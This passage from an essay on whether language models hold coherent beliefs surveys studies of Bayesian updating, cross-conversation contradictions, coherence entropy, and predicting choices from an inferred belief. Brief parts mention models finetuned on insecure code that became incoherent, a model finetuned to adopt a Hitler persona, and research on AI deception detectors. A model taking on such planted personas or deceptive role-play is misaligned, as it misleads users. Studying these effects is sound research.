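Models also have trouble changing their degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Chen, Jörke and colleagues studied inconsistencies in how models do this in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026). *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models that answered without first reasoning in writing failed to update accurately, even in a simple artificial world where a formula gives the right probabilities. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found that larger and more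 capable models came closer to Bayes' rule. Those models came from five families and had been through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text.

A language model's probabilities can change without new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and its probabilities drifted over the first few answers. A coherent forecaster can't expect its probabilities to drift like this, because if it expected to be 80% sure after repeating itself a few times, it would already be 80% sure.

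### Contradictions across turns and conversations

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the game of twenty questions, in which a player must keep one thing in mind while answering questions about it. A model received a list of ten numbers or ten things, such as animals, and had to choose one secretly. A second model then asked it yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that the question could not affect the real game. The table gives the share of turns on which the named item changed.

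| Model | Choosing a number | Choosing a thing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

These models changed their item at least once in 95% or more of the games, often without contradicting their earlier answers. After answering that its animal is black and white, for example, a model can switch from a panda to a zebra without anyone noticing.

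Luo and colleagues interpret this as a lack of stable internal beliefs, but the models may never have chosen anything. The choice appears nowhere in the conversation, and the text of a conversation is normally all a chatbot carries from one turn to the next. When the researchers wrote an item into the conversation, the models did keep to it. Without one, a model could play by giving answers that fit at least one remaining item, and name one of those items only when asked. If so, it didn't hold a series of conflicting beliefs about its choice, because it had no such belief until the researchers' question produced one. The mistake was to assume that it had.

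A model with coherent beliefs may also give contradictory answers to an ordinary question, because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options and has to name one anyway. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. Each model answered every question twenty times in separate conversations, and could say that it had no opinion. Another language model then sorted each set of twenty answers into groups that contradicted one another.

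The researchers measured the spread of the answers by their entropy,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The quantity e^H gives the effective number of positions that the model takes. It is 1 if all twenty answers agree, 2 if they divide evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if nineteen agree and one dissents.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. Results differed greatly for models that researchers had finetuned, or trained further, on a narrow set of examples. One, trained to write code with security holes, averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 gave the same account of itself all twenty times, while the version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts.

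Two of the finetuned models had also become much worse at arithmetic, which may explain part of their incoherence. But most of the others had lost no mathematical ability and still contradicted themselves more than the original model. In two cases, the researchers removed the problem by mixing an equal number of ordinary examples into the training data.

The low scores of the leading models are compatible with the studies of betting and probability, because Graham and colleagues designed their measure to detect only glaring contradictions. They warn that a low score does not mean that a model is coherent. A model that always advises against driving after four beers may still give slightly incoherent probabilities for share prices.

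Their study also bears on whether models become less coherent as they become more capable. Hägele and colleagues concluded in *The hot mess of AI* (2026) that the share of a model's errors due to random variation, rather than to a consistent mistake, can grow with its size. Graham and his co-authors object that this share can be high even for a model that hardly varies. A model that answers a question correctly eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, 1, because all its error comes from variation, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores only 0.125. They reanalysed the data for three families of models using four other measures and found that the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest.

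### One degree of belief and sixteen answers

Most of these experiments test for violations of some norm. Smolin and Wilder instead tested how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour by ascribing a degree of belief to it, which is what matters on Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationist view. The test used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

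In one case from the game, the model sees what a player called Alex knows and has to judge whether another player, Jamie, is a werewolf. It responds to sixteen different prompts about Jamie. One asks for a probability, a second for one of five ranges of probability, and a third for a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen ask for decisions. One simply asks whether to vote Jamie out, and the rest present the choice in three ways, with four versions of each:

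- **A threshold.** Vote Jamie out if the probability is at least 20%.
- **A bet.** Accept or decline a bet that gains four points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses one otherwise.
- **Unequal costs.** Decide how to vote if sparing a werewolf is four times as bad as voting out an innocent player.

An agent that maximises expected value would act at the same probability, 20%, in all three examples. The other versions correspond to 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

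The observer assumes that a single hidden degree of belief z lies behind all sixteen responses to a case. For the yes-or-no decisions, she uses the rule logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z), with a separate α and a separate positive β for each decision. When the model reports a probability, she treats the report as a random draw from the distribution

Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ),

whose average is z and whose scatter shrinks as φ grows. Given z, she treats the sixteen responses as independent. This means that z has to explain all of the connections between them. If the model's votes and its bets both depended on some further opinion about Jamie, her predictions would suffer.

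The researchers estimated α, β, φ and the overall distribution of z from some of the cases and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

For the most capable of the nine models tested, the predictions had a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases with different responses that a prediction puts in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. They were much worse for weak models, such as Gemma 3 4B. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or letting the responses depend on z more flexibly, made almost no difference.

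A harder test asked whether the inferred belief would predict responses to a kind of decision the observer had never seen the model make. The researchers replaced the separate rules for each decision with a shared one,

logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. They could then estimate α and β from two ways of presenting the choice and predict the third, or estimate them from two subject areas and predict the third. For the strongest models, the predictions remained highly accurate even when both the presentation and the subject were new, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. Those for weaker models became much less accurate.

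Suppose that z is 0.25 for Jamie and α is 0. The shared rule then gives these probabilities of acting:

| Threshold in the prompt | Perfect chooser | β = 5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | More than 99% | 75% |
| 20% | 100% | 81% | 57% |
| 33.3% | 0% | 12% | 40% |

When β is 1, a single choice is weak evidence of the model's belief, but its choices still shift in the right direction as the threshold changes. Weak language models had similarly weak and noisy links between belief and action, while strong ones came closer to acting on a sharp threshold.

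Weak models also responded to how a choice was presented. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action when the prompt stated a threshold. Such a model might assign a 60% probability to Jamie being a werewolf and still refuse a bet that pays two to one, although the bet is profitable on average at any probability above 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether this is irrational, since it could reflect risk aversion. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds they illustrate.

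This could reconcile their findings with those of Pal and his co-authors, who compared each bet with the best bet for the model's stated confidence. A model reluctant to bet would do badly on that comparison even if it accepted more bets as its confidence rose. Smolin and Wilder's observer would learn the model's real threshold and could still predict its behaviour. The two studies also used different models and questions, so reluctance may explain only part of the difference.

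The best models could report their own degree of belief fairly well. The observer's predictions from a single probability they stated were more than 90% as successful as its predictions from all their other responses. The stated probability was a much poorer summary for weak models.

### What the predictions assume

Smolin and Wilder's observer assumes orderly links between a single degree of belief and a model's responses. She does not assume that the model always takes the best action, uses the threshold it was told to use, or responds the same way to equivalent choices. She also does not assume that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Her success supports Jago's claim that we can ascribe beliefs in practice without assuming perfect rationality.

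It also supports Davidson and Cherniak on the need for some rationality. If β were zero, she could learn nothing about a model's beliefs from its decisions, and knowing its beliefs would not help her predict its decisions. The results for weak models come closest to this. Smolin and Wilder are undecided about such models. They write in one place that even less capable models can be usefully described as having degrees of belief, and in another that early ones need not be. We should expect this if having a belief depends on a cluster of connections that can weaken gradually.

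Defenders of the assumption of perfect rationality can reply that the strongest models came close to it, so an observer who assumed perfect choice might have predicted them well. The study did not include such an observer. A single action on the wrong side of a model's threshold would have refuted her hypothesis. To learn that the assumption was nearly right for GPT-5.6 Terra and badly wrong for Gemma 3 4B, she would have needed a rule that allowed for both near-perfect and highly imperfect choice.

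However, the test covers only a small part of rationality, because each case concerns a single yes-or-no question. A model might give Jamie a 60% chance of being a werewolf in response to all sixteen prompts and, if asked, a 60% chance of being innocent. The observer could still predict this model perfectly, because she never asks the second question. A model could therefore pass the test despite having plenty of the incoherence that *Dutch Books for Language Models* measures, which is between answers to different questions. The models also make each decision in one step. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work whether beliefs would predict a model as well during a long task, in which it has to remember and combine its earlier conclusions.

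A sceptic could also explain the success without beliefs. A patient's age, diabetes and blood pressure might separately push the model towards "likely", "screen" and "accept the bet", and z would then measure how alarming the patient's profile looks. A simple risk calculator with adjustable thresholds would pass the test too. Smolin and Wilder accept that someone could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An interpretationist might ascribe a belief even to the calculator, as McCarthy did to the thermostat. If belief requires inference, the model must also draw conclusions from the claim that the patient is ill, which these experiments did not test.

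### What holds the belief

When a language model gives contradictory answers in two conversations, the answers may come from different believers. Goldstein recognised this when he distinguished a model from the agent in a single conversation. The believer could be the trained model, which is the set of numbers, or "weights", that all its conversations share. It could also be an instance, which is those weights together with the text of one conversation, or a persona, a character that the model may play in many conversations.

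*From Prompts to Posteriors* gives some support to treating the instance as what holds the beliefs. It found that probabilities elicited in different conversations often broke three rules: that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to 1, that a claim is at least as probable as anything that entails it, and that equivalent claims are equally probable. Within one dialogue, the stronger models mostly obeyed these rules, though an instance can adjust its later answers to fit its earlier ones.

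Smolin and Wilder's branching test avoids this by not letting the model state a number at first. They asked a model to reason in writing about a case, such as how likely Jamie was to be a werewolf, and collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each case. They then made five copies of each piece and had the model continue each copy independently to give a probability. With thirty cases in each subject area, this produced 750 answers per area for each of the two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

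About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning the copies started from. Suppose one piece focuses on Jamie's silence and leads to answers around 50%, while another focuses on Jamie's helpful suggestions and leads to answers around 20%. An observer who ascribed a single belief to the weights would say the model was about 35% sure and very erratic. If she ascribed beliefs to instances, she would find two fairly steady believers who had thought about the case differently. How noisy an agent appears therefore depends partly on whether we take the agent to be the weights or an instance. But the other half of the variation remained among copies that shared the same reasoning, so ascribing beliefs to instances does not remove all the noise.

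We could remove the incoherence by treating every answer as coming from a new believer, but ascribing beliefs would then predict nothing. Dividing a single believer's beliefs into fragments has the same weakness when the modeller can add fragments at will. Smolin and Wilder's test provides an independent check by measuring whether a narrower choice of believer improves predictions. They collected sixteen responses after each of twenty pieces of reasoning, then predicted some responses from others. Responses that followed the same piece of reasoning generally gave better predictions than those that followed a different one, sometimes by a large margin. The latter still had some predictive value, as we would expect if instances of a model get many of their beliefs from their shared weights.

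Whether to attribute a belief to a model or to a single instance of it may therefore depend on the subject. The leading models in Graham and colleagues' study took nearly the same position in every conversation about whether to drive after four beers, so it is fairly accurate to say that the model believes driving is unsafe. When the question is whether Jamie is a werewolf, it is better to describe what one instance believes after it has thought about the evidence.

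Personas are harder to assess. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model readily plays a character its instructions describe, which makes it unclear whether a false statement is meant to deceive or is part of the role. They also found that a prompt can sometimes seem to change what a model believes. If it does, a model that contradicts what it said elsewhere may be sincere both times. They think claims about the beliefs and goals of current models are difficult to establish at best, and that there may be no fact that settles them.

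A persona can explain contradictory answers only if it is reasonably coherent. Researchers had finetuned one of the models in Graham and colleagues' study on harmless biographical details that together matched Adolf Hitler, and it seemed to have adopted him as a persona. When asked who it was, it often said Hitler, but it was equally likely to give his name when a user asked, "Who am I?" A character who believed he was Hitler would not think everyone he met was Hitler too, so a general tendency to bring Hitler up explains the answers better.
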